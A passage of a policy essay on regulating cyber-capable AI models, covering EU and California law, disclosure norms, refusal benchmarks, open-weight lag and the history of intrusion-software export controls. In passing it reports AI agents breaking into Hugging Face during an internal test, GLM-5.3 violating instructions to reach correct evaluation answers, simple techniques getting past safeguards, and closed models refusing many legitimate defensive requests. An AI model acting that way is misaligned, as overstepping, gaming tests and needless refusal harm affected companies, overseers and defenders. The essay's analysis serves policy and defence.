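The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, about 20 months before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, so legislators had no restricted release of this kind to copy. They still anticipated the problem. CMS points out that the act's introductory text names offensive cyber capabilities among the systemic risks for which developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties.

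But the act leaves much of the detail of how developers should meet those duties to a Code of Practice, which they may choose to sign. Independent experts drafted the Code with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework much like the ones companies had promised in Seoul 14 months earlier.

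The Code adds duties that SB 53 lacks. According to CMS, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment two weeks before it puts a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is up to $15 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

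The developer still decides what "acceptable" means. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objects that neither the act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce cyber risk or how to measure the reduction. European legislators created the duty before the relevant company practice existed, but what it requires still depends heavily on the companies.

### Vulnerability disclosure: a much slower path

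Coordinated vulnerability disclosure also began as a custom. In the 1990s, people who found software flaws argued over whether to tell the maker or the public first. Around 2000, a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy on how to contact the maker and how long to wait for a reply. Others wrote their own policies, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard, ISO/IEC 29147, in 2014.

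Legal duties came later still. In 2020 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, obliges manufacturers of digital products to have such a policy. It also requires them to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, a duty the custom had never included. The act doesn't set how long a finder must wait before publishing, which is still a matter of custom.

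Vulnerability disclosure took about 14 years to go from a published policy to a formal standard, and about 24 to reach broad legal duties. During that time, software makers and people who found flaws could learn from thousands of disclosures. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that the practice matured once it had channels for receiving reports, timelines and legal protection for people who report in good faith. California turned safety frameworks into law 16 months after the Seoul promise, before developers had agreed on what "significantly" means in a cyber threshold. Lawmakers therefore copied the frameworks much earlier, with far less evidence that they worked.

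### What doesn't fit the pattern

Legislatures in California and New York passed bans on unreasonably risky releases, in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, although no company practice had given them a legal standard for such a ban. The governors then blocked or removed the bans. Both gave reasons related to the quality of the rules, but lobbying probably mattered too. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that New York's changes followed pressure from the technology industry. These cases suggest that binding rules follow company practice more because companies and governors will accept such rules than because lawmakers lack other ideas.

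Governments can also act without copying what companies already do. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it used export controls, an existing legal power that AI companies had no part in designing. China is another exception. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says developers there must register algorithms, moderate content and undergo security assessments for some models, and calls the regime more prescriptive and centralised than California's disclosure rules.

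Given these exceptions, law seems most likely to follow company practice when a legislature is writing general duties in peacetime and the companies can lobby over the text. It seems less likely to do so in an emergency, when officials use the powers they already have, or in a country whose government doesn't need the companies' agreement.

### Do the companies end up writing their own rules?

Critics of this approach accept much of the forecast that binding rules will follow company practice, but they dislike that outcome. Just Security argues that Anthropic made a reasonable choice with Mythos, but that existing laws would also leave the choice to the next company, which might not make a reasonable one. It proposes letting regulators test a model before deployment and pause its release if the risk is too high.

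The design of SB 53 gives this objection some force. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague one. A developer can also change its promises. When OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, with GPT-6 Astra nearly ready, the California law required it to publish and explain any material change within 30 days, but not to get anyone else's approval. The $1 million penalty is also a weak deterrent, since it is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need a framework.

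Companies and regulators also draw on the same small group of experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on *Trust but Verify*, is now at OpenAI, and one of its writers, Michael Chen, has joined the California office that receives incident reports. The report discloses all three moves, which don't show that anyone's advice was biased.

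Still, the industry was divided over these laws. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement that trade groups opposed. The revenue threshold also weakens the argument that big developers wanted the laws in order to burden small competitors, because it exempts them from most of the duties.

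### Would early rules freeze mistakes?

Defenders of a light approach reply that a regulator who writes detailed rules now will probably get them wrong, and that bad rules are hard to remove. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. In CyberScoop's *The AI security race needs accountability, not overregulation*, Art Gilliland makes the related argument that many compliance regimes lead organisations to work towards the requirements instead of the outcome. Gilliland runs a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the matter, but the problem will be familiar to many people who have filled in a security questionnaire.

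This is a good argument against writing today's technical tests into a statute, but a weaker one against giving a regulator power over releases, because legislators can let the regulator revise its tests. Anthropic asked for rules that regulators could update. California instead took away the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's scope. A state department will recommend changes each year, and the legislature will have to pass them. New York's regulator can write further rules without a new statute, so New York is better placed to correct some mistakes.

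Rules that copy company practice can also lock in its mistakes. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still covers only models above a computing threshold, and Anthropic warned when it endorsed the bill that some powerful models might not be covered. The threshold would exclude a small model that is very good at finding zero-days.

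SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks at any time, so the law doesn't freeze what the frameworks contain. That is also why critics say the companies write their own rules. A legislature faces this problem whether its rules are strict or light. If it wants them to change quickly, it has to decide who may change them, and SB 53 gives that power mostly to the developer.

### Will follow, or should follow?

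The forecast that law will follow company practice is about politics and could be true even if the practice is bad. Uren forecasts something like this. Bailey instead recommends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, and Just Security recommends something stricter. Evidence for the forecast doesn't settle which recommendation is right. For example, 16 companies have promised to publish frameworks, which shows that publishing them is feasible but is little evidence of whether the frameworks prevent attacks.

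The forecast is well supported for disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports signs of a consensus on making developers implement and publish safety frameworks, and three US states now require this. The forecast has much less support for the decisions that matter most with cyber-capable models, such as who gets access and when. The state laws require developers to publish their general restrictions on use, but they don't set criteria for trusted access, require companies to explain refusals, or let applicants appeal. Executive Order 14409 comes closer to regulating access, but it is voluntary.

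If lawmakers copy companies' access programmes, groups such as software maintainers and hospitals will have no right to be heard before a developer releases a model, unless lawmakers add one. Companies have sometimes consulted such groups when it suited them, as Anthropic did before expanding Glasswing, but their programmes don't give those groups a right to be consulted. SB 53 doesn't require developers to consult anyone before release either. It lets members of the public report an incident after it happens, and it requires the state to consider outside views when recommending new definitions.

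## Why is it hard to write a rule for cyber capability?

A legislature that wanted to go beyond company frameworks would have to decide which models to restrict, what those models may help with, and who may use them in the meantime. Each decision raises technical problems. Most have partial solutions, but several of these work only while the developer still controls the model.

### The same request can be defence or attack

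In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face asked leading models to help it respond, they refused critical parts of the work, and the company switched to open-weight models. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) starts from this case and presents a benchmark that measures two kinds of error, refusing defenders and helping attackers.

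The benchmark contains 430 vulnerabilities, most of them from real software. For each one, a model is asked separately to find and explain the flaw, to build a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to build a working exploit. The researchers count every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept fall between the two, so three security experts rated each one on a four-point scale by how much work an attacker would still have to do. A demonstration at the lowest level might only crash a program, while one at the highest level already does the damage or needs only a trivial change to do it. The researchers count the two lower levels as safe and the two upper levels as risky.

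The scale seems to track something real. When the researchers gave two open-weight models the top-rated proofs of concept, each model produced working exploits in 26 of 27 cases, up from 15 and 21 without them. But the experts found the scale hard to apply. Pairs of experts agreed on the rating only about half the time, and in roughly one comparison in six they disagreed about whether the request was safe or risky. A regulator can hardly expect an automatic filter to classify requests more reliably than the experts did.

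Saebo and colleagues then tested ten models. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request. They also refused every proof of concept that the experts had rated safe, and some refused many explanations. Overall, these five models refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests. The three open-weight models almost never refused. They completed 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

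The main score adds the share of safe requests a model helps with to the share of risky requests it refuses, and subtracts one, so a perfect model scores 1. A crude filter that allowed explanations and blocked everything else, without looking at the details of the request, would score 0.733. None of the ten models scored higher than that, though GPT-6 Astra came closest, with 0.724.

Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once. They also made a policy choice by scoring all help with a working exploit as an error, although a company that hires someone to break into its own network may want that help. The results are therefore better evidence about what help anonymous users should get than about what help vetted users should get.

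A more careful refusal policy might do better. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose judging a request by its technical content and ignoring the purpose the user states. In their motivating example, three leading models received two requests for identical actions and refused only one, because the introductions differed. The researchers, most of them from Irregular, worked with security practitioners to find five properties that should decide such cases.

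| Property | What the experts rate | Lowest to highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | The harm if the request served an attack | Negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that the answer demonstrates | Non-expert to ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could protect the user | Negligible to essential |
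| Expected frequency | How often legitimate users ask for this | Almost never to routinely |

A model that checks a program for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Looking for common security flaws contributes a little, and writing exploits for them contributes much more. A model that also finds machines on the internet and runs the exploits against them would be carrying out nearly the whole attack. A company can then set its own cut-offs for which requests to allow. The strictest policy in the paper allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate.

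Linder and colleagues describe their framework as organised expert judgment and don't claim it is an objective measure. They leave open how a computer would assign the ratings, and their experts disagreed about some of them. The framework also applies to one request at a time, so it can miss a harmful task that a user has split across several requests. One remedy they suggest is giving verified users a more permissive policy, as OpenAI and Anthropic now do.

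The framework is probably more useful to lawmakers as a way to make companies explain themselves than as a rule. A plain ban on helping with attacks would repeat the mistake of the controls on intrusion software, which also covered defenders' tools. A legislature could instead require each developer to set and publish its own cut-offs and apply them consistently.

### A test result depends on more than the model

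A capability threshold is useful only if someone can measure whether a model has crossed it. That is hard because a model's performance depends heavily on the software around it, the computing budget and the user's skill. Niels Provos gives the best-known example in *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*. Uren cites his rediscovery of bugs that Mythos had found.

To show what Mythos Preview could do, Anthropic highlighted a 27-year-old flaw that the model had found in the operating system OpenBSD. Provos had reviewed the faulty code and added it to the system in 1998. He wanted to know whether older models could find the flaw too, so he built a workflow in which a coordinating agent sends specialised agents to study the code, propose a flaw and test the proposal. The agents record their work in a shared journal, so each can start afresh without losing the others' findings.

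In the first run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but did not produce a demonstration. Provos then worked directly with Claude Opus 4.6, which, with some steering, reproduced the crash on a running system. He used the experience to improve the workflow, which then found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs across four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found an 18-year-old flaw without manual steering. An investigation cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus.

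Anthropic warns that rediscovering known flaws can be a poor test, because a model may remember the answer. That is less of a concern here, since Opus 4.6 came out two months before Anthropic announced the OpenBSD flaw, and the workflow also found new flaws. The experiment therefore shows fairly convincingly that an older model in a well-organised workflow can find serious vulnerabilities. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company wrote that AI models could find severe flaws at scale.

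The experiment doesn't show that the older models are as capable as Mythos. Provos chose the OpenBSD code knowing that it contained a flaw, and a human expert helped at the hardest points. Model quality still mattered, because a smaller model he tried could not run the workflow at all. Most importantly, he was mostly testing discovery, and an attacker also needs an exploit. The security company Vidoc replicated other Mythos findings with public models and also distinguished discovery from exploitation. Its write-up, *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, concludes that the building blocks are widely available but that using them reliably is still difficult.

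Government tests support the distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them. One benchmark in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives models 41 known flaws in Chrome's engine for running web programs and asks them to build the most powerful exploits they can. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. A threshold based on exploiting flaws would have set Mythos apart from many older models that a threshold based on finding flaws would have put in the same class.

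The token budget can affect a test result as much as the choice of task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which estimated the length of task, measured in human expert time, that models complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.3 Codex was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. If a law set its threshold at eight hours, the model would be below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one. At the pace Lyptus measured, a doubling every 5.7 months, the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of model development.

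Even a generous test gives only a lower bound. AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The institute thought better surrounding software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes. Scores can also be too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular found GLM-5.3 violating its instructions in some evaluations.

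A rule could deal with much of this by specifying the test conditions. It could require developers to switch safeguards off, use the best available software and a large budget, and test again when outsiders find a better method. The tests need not be expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429, so a dozen runs would cost roughly $5,000, although AISI needed months to build the range. It is harder to decide what to do when outsiders improve the software around a model that is already public. A new test might then put the model above the threshold when many people already rely on it.

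### Safeguards can fail

Some rules would let a company release a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough. The regulator would then have to decide what "good enough" means for safeguards that sometimes fail.

One problem is that a model can look well protected in one test and unprotected in another. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten exploit-building tasks that came without a malicious explanation. GLM-5.2 would have scored fairly well under a law that measured safeguards only by openly malicious requests.

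Developers also differ widely in how well their safeguards work. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model between 64% and 100% of the time, while none of them worked on the protected Claude models. The comparison covers only the techniques they tried, and it needs independent confirmation because the researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Anthropic has also had a dispute over a safeguard failure in Fable 5.

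A refusal can also come too late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace by the time the request ended in a refusal. A measure based only on refusals would count all 12 as successful refusals.

Since no developer can promise that safeguards will never fail, a workable rule would probably punish slow correction more than a single failure. It could require developers to watch for misuse, close the accounts involved, fix the safeguard and tell the authorities. Such a rule suits closed models because the company can change the safeguards at any time. In CyberDualEval, 99.5% of the refusals by closed models came from filters and fallbacks that the providers run outside the model. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get those filters.

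### Open-weight models follow within months

A restriction on one company's closed model limits access to its capabilities only until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. AISI estimates this lag at 4 to 7 months, based on two kinds of test of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI's internal measurements put the gap at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

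Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer estimate that covers GLM-5.3, released in August. The estimate uses an index of cyber ability from the research group Epoch AI.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
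| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Open models in general | 5.7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures agree surprisingly well for such different tests, but the average leaves out a lot. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models. In midsummer, open models were still much weaker at building exploits.

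That advantage may not have lasted long. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found could also build complete exploits on its own. Barry's longer estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not caught up in every area, but a regulator may care more about a model's most dangerous ability than about its average ability.

Price also matters. On tasks both models solved reliably, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

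One option is to make open models worse at hacking before releasing them. In October, Moonshot AI said it had removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by 4 November. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and even the weakened model outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot also seems to have kept the model's general coding skills, which are useful for finding flaws.

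Removing an ability before release is promising because it doesn't depend on controlling users afterwards. But the reported reduction in ability is small, and a government can require removal only from developers it has power over. Defenders would also lose the use of that ability. Hugging Face needed an open-weight model because the closed ones had refused its requests.

### A rule on public release misses other uses

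OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face as part of an internal cybersecurity evaluation, not as a public product. A law that applied only when a company offered a model to customers would not have covered the activity that caused the harm.

A rule that applies only at release can miss risks from the developer's own use of a model. Before release, the developer may run the model without the public safeguards and give it more computing power and freedom to act than a customer would get. These risks are easy to overlook because a model is usually most closely guarded during this period. The EU's Code of Practice ties its full risk assessment to putting a model on the market. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but a summary may arrive too late to prevent an incident, and the law doesn't require approval from any authority.

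A developer has to test a model to learn whether it has reached a capability threshold, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. This complicates any rule whose duties begin at the threshold, wherever the developer uses the model. A rule that forbade all use until the developer had proved the model safe would also forbid the tests needed to prove it. Regulating the conditions of testing would make more sense, for example by requiring isolation from outside networks and a person who can stop the run.

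Government use is a separate gap. AISI often gets models before their public launch, and it tested the two Astra models with their safeguards switched off. CAISI likewise used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without some of their protections. Both institutes need this access to measure what the models can do. But governments use AI for more than testing, as the NCSC's Paul Chichester indicated when he described the British government's search for flaws. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Because GCHQ both protects networks and spies on them, it may have reasons to report some flaws and keep others secret.

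A law on commercial release doesn't settle which flaws a government must report. Legislators could write a separate disclosure duty for public agencies, but outsiders would struggle to check compliance because the agencies would keep their disclosure decisions secret. Legislators would also have to decide whether the body that reviews a company's model may use what it learns for offensive work. If it may, companies would have good reason to be less open with it.

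### Restriction gives the chosen users a head start

Anthropic intended Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, and AISI uses the same idea when it calls the lag of open-weight models a preparation time. Whether the preparation succeeds depends on a simple comparison. Let *F* be the days defenders need to find a flaw, *R* the days maintainers need to repair it, *I* the days users need to install the repair, and *L* the days until attackers have the same capability. Early access protects users from that flaw only if

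$$F + R + I < L.$$

Suppose a rule gives vetted defenders a model for a 30-day review before its public release, and they find a flaw on the last day. If the maintainer takes the full 90-day disclosure period to repair it, the repair is ready on day 120. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months is about 120 to 210 days, which leaves 0 to 90 days to install the repair.

The calculation assumes that the lag begins when the defenders get access, that the public model's safeguards hold until an open-weight rival arrives, and that nobody else finds the flaw sooner. These assumptions favour the defenders. The installation times below are also assumptions, chosen to represent different kinds of user.

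| Where users install the repair | Installation time | Total | Margin if the lag is 120 days | Margin if the lag is 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service run by the maintainer | 0 days | 120 days | 0 | +90 |
| Browser with automatic updates | 14 days | 134 days | −14 | +76 |
| Company network that tests updates first | 60 days | 180 days | −60 | +30 |
| Hospital or factory equipment | 180 days | 300 days | −180 | −90 |

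No users finish early with the shorter lag. The longer lag gives most of them enough time to do so, but the hospital still finishes three months late. The 30-day review is also shorter than the 90-day disclosure period, so a flaw that a defender reports on the first day of the review may remain unrepaired for 60 days after the public release. During that time, users depend entirely on the model's safeguards.

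If maintainers needed 30 days instead of 90 to make repairs, every margin would improve by 60 days. The company network would then break even with the shorter lag, but the hospital would still be 30 days late with the longer lag. For users like the hospital, installation takes most of the time, and access to a better model doesn't shorten installation much.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers exploit a flaw before users receive the update. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 in computing. Once a fix is public, attackers no longer need a model that can find the flaw unaided, so the margins in the table are too optimistic. Maintainers can reduce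 this danger by keeping the fix private until the update is ready, although open-source projects often work in public.

Some attackers may not have to wait. Provos argues that well-funded groups already search for zero-days with organised teams of AI agents, and that lists of approved users don't restrict them. For any flaw such a group can find with an older model, *L* is zero and there is no head start. Restriction is therefore most useful against attackers with less money or skill, and against exploits that need the new model.

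Provos would instead use the time to put in place controls that limit the damage from flaws nobody has fixed yet, such as physical security keys, blocking outgoing connections by default, and allowing only approved programs to run. He argues in *The day after the zero-days* (2026) that defenders can't win by patching faster, because attackers can pay for more searches while users can't absorb updates at the same rate. In his own analysis of public breach reports, three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the incidents.

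That figure is an estimate of what would have happened, and the breaches may not resemble future attacks with AI. Still, his advice fits the calculation well, because a hospital that can't update a device for six months may be able to block its outgoing connections much sooner. These controls also take time to adopt. Google began using hardware keys internally around 2010, but most companies still rely on passwords.

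The time a defender has also depends on when it gets access. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing about two months after launching it. On the same assumptions, an organisation that joined 60 days late would be too late with the shorter lag, even if its users installed repairs immediately. With the longer lag, it would have 30 days left for installation instead of 90. A maintainer that Anthropic never invited has to wait for someone else to find and report the flaws.

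## What did public consultation change in the rules on intrusion software?

Governments have tried once before to control technology for exploiting software flaws. In December 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added tools for "intrusion software" to their shared list of dual-use goods. The wording also covered a lot of ordinary security work, and the US government learned how much when it asked for public comment. The members then narrowed the wording, but US controls didn't take effect until 2022.

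### The wording of 2013

Britain and France negotiated the new control after the Arab Spring, when it emerged that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software bought from Western companies (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Human rights groups had pressed for limits on this trade. One of them, Privacy International (2018), later told the US Commerce Department that it still welcomed the 2013 agreement.

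The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, it must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that the program runs someone else's instructions. Many exploits fit this description. The members controlled systems and software for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, as quoted by Just Security, but not intrusion software itself. They also controlled the technology, which in export law includes know-how, for developing intrusion software.

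Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* reports that officials involved in drafting the rules said they never meant to cover legitimate research tools. But exporters have to follow the text, which made no exception for research.

### The proposal of 2015

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no legal force of its own, so each member has to write national rules. On 20 May 2015 the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published its draft, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exemptions. The Bureau said the controls covered products for penetration testing and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". It would normally have refused licences for anything with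 zero-day exploit capabilities.

Under the draft, coordinated disclosure would have been harder than the public disclosure it is meant to replace. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a zero-day in a program that volunteers in Germany maintain, and writes a short exploit to prove it. The researcher would probably have needed a licence to send the volunteers the exploit, and the Bureau would have started from a presumption of refusal. But US export rules generally don't cover published information, so the researcher could have posted the exploit for everyone, including attackers, without a licence.

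The Bureau consulted the public in 2015 although it didn't have to. US agencies must normally invite comments on a draft rule, but military and foreign affairs are exempt, and the Bureau said this exemption applied. The US government therefore has no general duty to consult before imposing export controls, such as those it used against two Anthropic models in June 2026. In 2015 the Bureau admitted that the effect on businesses was "unknown to BIS", allowed two months for comments, and asked directly whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

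### What the commenters knew

The Bureau later reported in the Federal Register (2021) that it had received almost 300 comments. Many said the controls were too broad and inaccurately described the items they were meant to cover. Many also said the controls would place a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, or warned that the control on know-how "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research".

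The commenters knew how defenders worked. Security companies such as Symantec and FireEye pointed out that their products hook into other programs and change how those programs run, which is part of the definition of intrusion software. Researchers routinely exchange exploits, often across borders, to show that a flaw is real. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) reports that commenters also gave the Bureau hypothetical scenarios to show how the rule would affect research. The drafters had been thinking about companies that sell spying tools to governments, and they couldn't tell from that who else used the same techniques.

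Some critics sympathised with the aim of the controls, which made the objections harder to dismiss as an attempt by companies to protect their sales. Hinck writes that human rights and internet freedom groups joined industry in opposing the draft. The Open Technology Institute (2015) filed a joint comment with another digital rights group and a computer scientist who studied internet restrictions. In *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement*, Grooten (2017) thought it made sense for such controls to cover digital weapons, although the Wassenaar Arrangement was controversial among his colleagues.

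Public comments alone may not have persuaded the government to renegotiate. A House committee also criticised the Commerce Department, and the Bureau lists Congress among those whose views were persuasive. The substance of the case for renegotiating probably came from the comments, with much of the pressure coming from Congress.

### Two rounds of renegotiation

The Bureau decided against amending its draft because much of the problem was in the international text. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced that the United States would try to have the intrusion software controls removed altogether. Technical security experts joined the US negotiating team, where they could help write a solution.

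Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement amended the entries on intrusion software tools at their 2016 meeting, according to the Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (February 2017). Its slides on the 2016 changes show the new wording, "generation, command and control or delivery", which drops "operation" and "communication with". Hinck instead writes that the 2016 talks failed and dates all the changes to December 2017, a year after members had dropped those terms.

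"Command and control" is the security field's term for directing malicious software after it has infected a machine. It describes what an attacker does much better than "communication with", which could also cover a researcher's tool for studying malicious code. But the change didn't satisfy industry. In April 2017, the software trade association BSA (2017) still urged the US government not to apply the controls until member countries had fixed the remaining defects.

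In December 2017 the members added the exemptions that researchers needed most. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) lists new notes and definitions for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response". The control on know-how no longer applies to either activity. In the US version, vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", or analysing it with them, to resolve it. The Texan researcher could now send the proof to Germany without a licence. Members also exempted ordinary software updates that a system's owner has authorised.

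These exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), Bratus had argued that the original definition failed because it tried to describe a technical capability without considering intent. Linder and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for AI models, judging a request by its content and ignoring the stated purpose. They could both be right, because an exporter usually knows the recipient and is legally responsible for the transfer, while an anonymous user can easily claim any purpose. Exemptions like those of 2017 are therefore easier to apply in a trusted access programme than in a public chatbot.

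The United States didn't get the controls removed, and the broad definition of intrusion software stayed in place. Hinck doubted that the exemptions would help legitimate security products that fit the definition but aren't used for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.

### The US rule, at last

The Bureau published its new rule on 21 October 2021. It introduced a licence requirement for these tools, along with a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which works roughly as follows:

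- Exporters need no licence for most destinations, but they can't use the exception for a few heavily sanctioned countries.
- They generally need a licence to supply governments on a longer list of countries of concern.
- For private customers in some of those countries, they need a licence unless the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. They can also send most of these tools to banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies without one.
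- They lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

The Bureau invited comments again and received 12, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2022). The drop from almost 300 suggests that the new text had resolved most of the objections, though some people may have lost interest after six years.

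The Bureau answered the comments in writing. When commenters called the definition of a government customer vague, it added a detailed list of examples. It also delayed the rule by 45 days and simplified a section full of double negatives. But it refused to drop the licence requirement for people acting on behalf of listed governments, even though one commenter warned that researchers would have to check a person's affiliations before talking to them. It also declined to widen the definitions of disclosure and incident response, and promised guidance instead.

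The Bureau's answer on cost was weaker. It had estimated that exporters would file 170 more licence applications a year at a total cost of $2,520, counting only about half an hour per form at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate because it left out the time exporters would spend working out whether they needed a licence at all. The Bureau replied that nobody had supplied a better figure.

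| Event | Date | Time since the 2013 decision |
|---|---|---|
| US proposes its first rule | 20 May 2015 | 1 year 5 months |
| Comments close | 20 July 2015 | 1 year 7 months |
| Members narrow the wording on tools | December 2016 | 3 years |
| Members exempt disclosure and incident response | December 2017 | 4 years |
| US controls take effect | 7 March 2022 | 8 years 3 months |
| US publishes the final rule | 26 May 2022 | 8 years 5 months |

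The consultation prevented the harm US researchers feared, because they never had to work under the 2015 draft. Researchers in the European Union did face controls, because the EU added intrusion software to its own control list in 2015. The delay also left dissidents, whom the controls were meant to protect, without these particular US limits on spying tools for more than eight years.

### Weighing secret flaws: the Vulnerabilities Equities Process

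The US government also has a procedure for decisions that rest on secret evidence. When an agency finds a zero-day, the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report it or keep it for spying, policing or military use. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017. Six months earlier, the WannaCry attack had shown the danger of hoarding flaws when it spread using an exploit leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA).

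Under the charter, an agency submits a flaw and recommends whether to disclose it. The other agencies have five business days to agree or object. If they object, the agencies discuss the case within seven more, and an interagency board then decides, by majority vote if necessary. The NSA runs the secretariat, and the board includes the CIA and the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and Commerce. They weigh the flaw's intelligence value against considerations such as how many people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw. They reconsider withheld flaws every year.

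Software makers and users don't take part. Homeland Security and Commerce can speak up for them, but the affected company learns of the case only if the government decides to disclose. The public gets the charter and some summary figures. In their first public count, the intelligence agencies reported 39 disclosed flaws for 2023, including ten that the government had previously held back, which shows that the yearly review can reverse decisions. But the agencies didn't publish how many flaws they kept secret, so outsiders can't tell how often the government chooses secrecy.

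The scale is also very different. Partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. A board that debates each flaw could not keep up with that rate, but it might be able to decide just once whether a model is ready for release.

### Asking about open weights: the NTIA consultation

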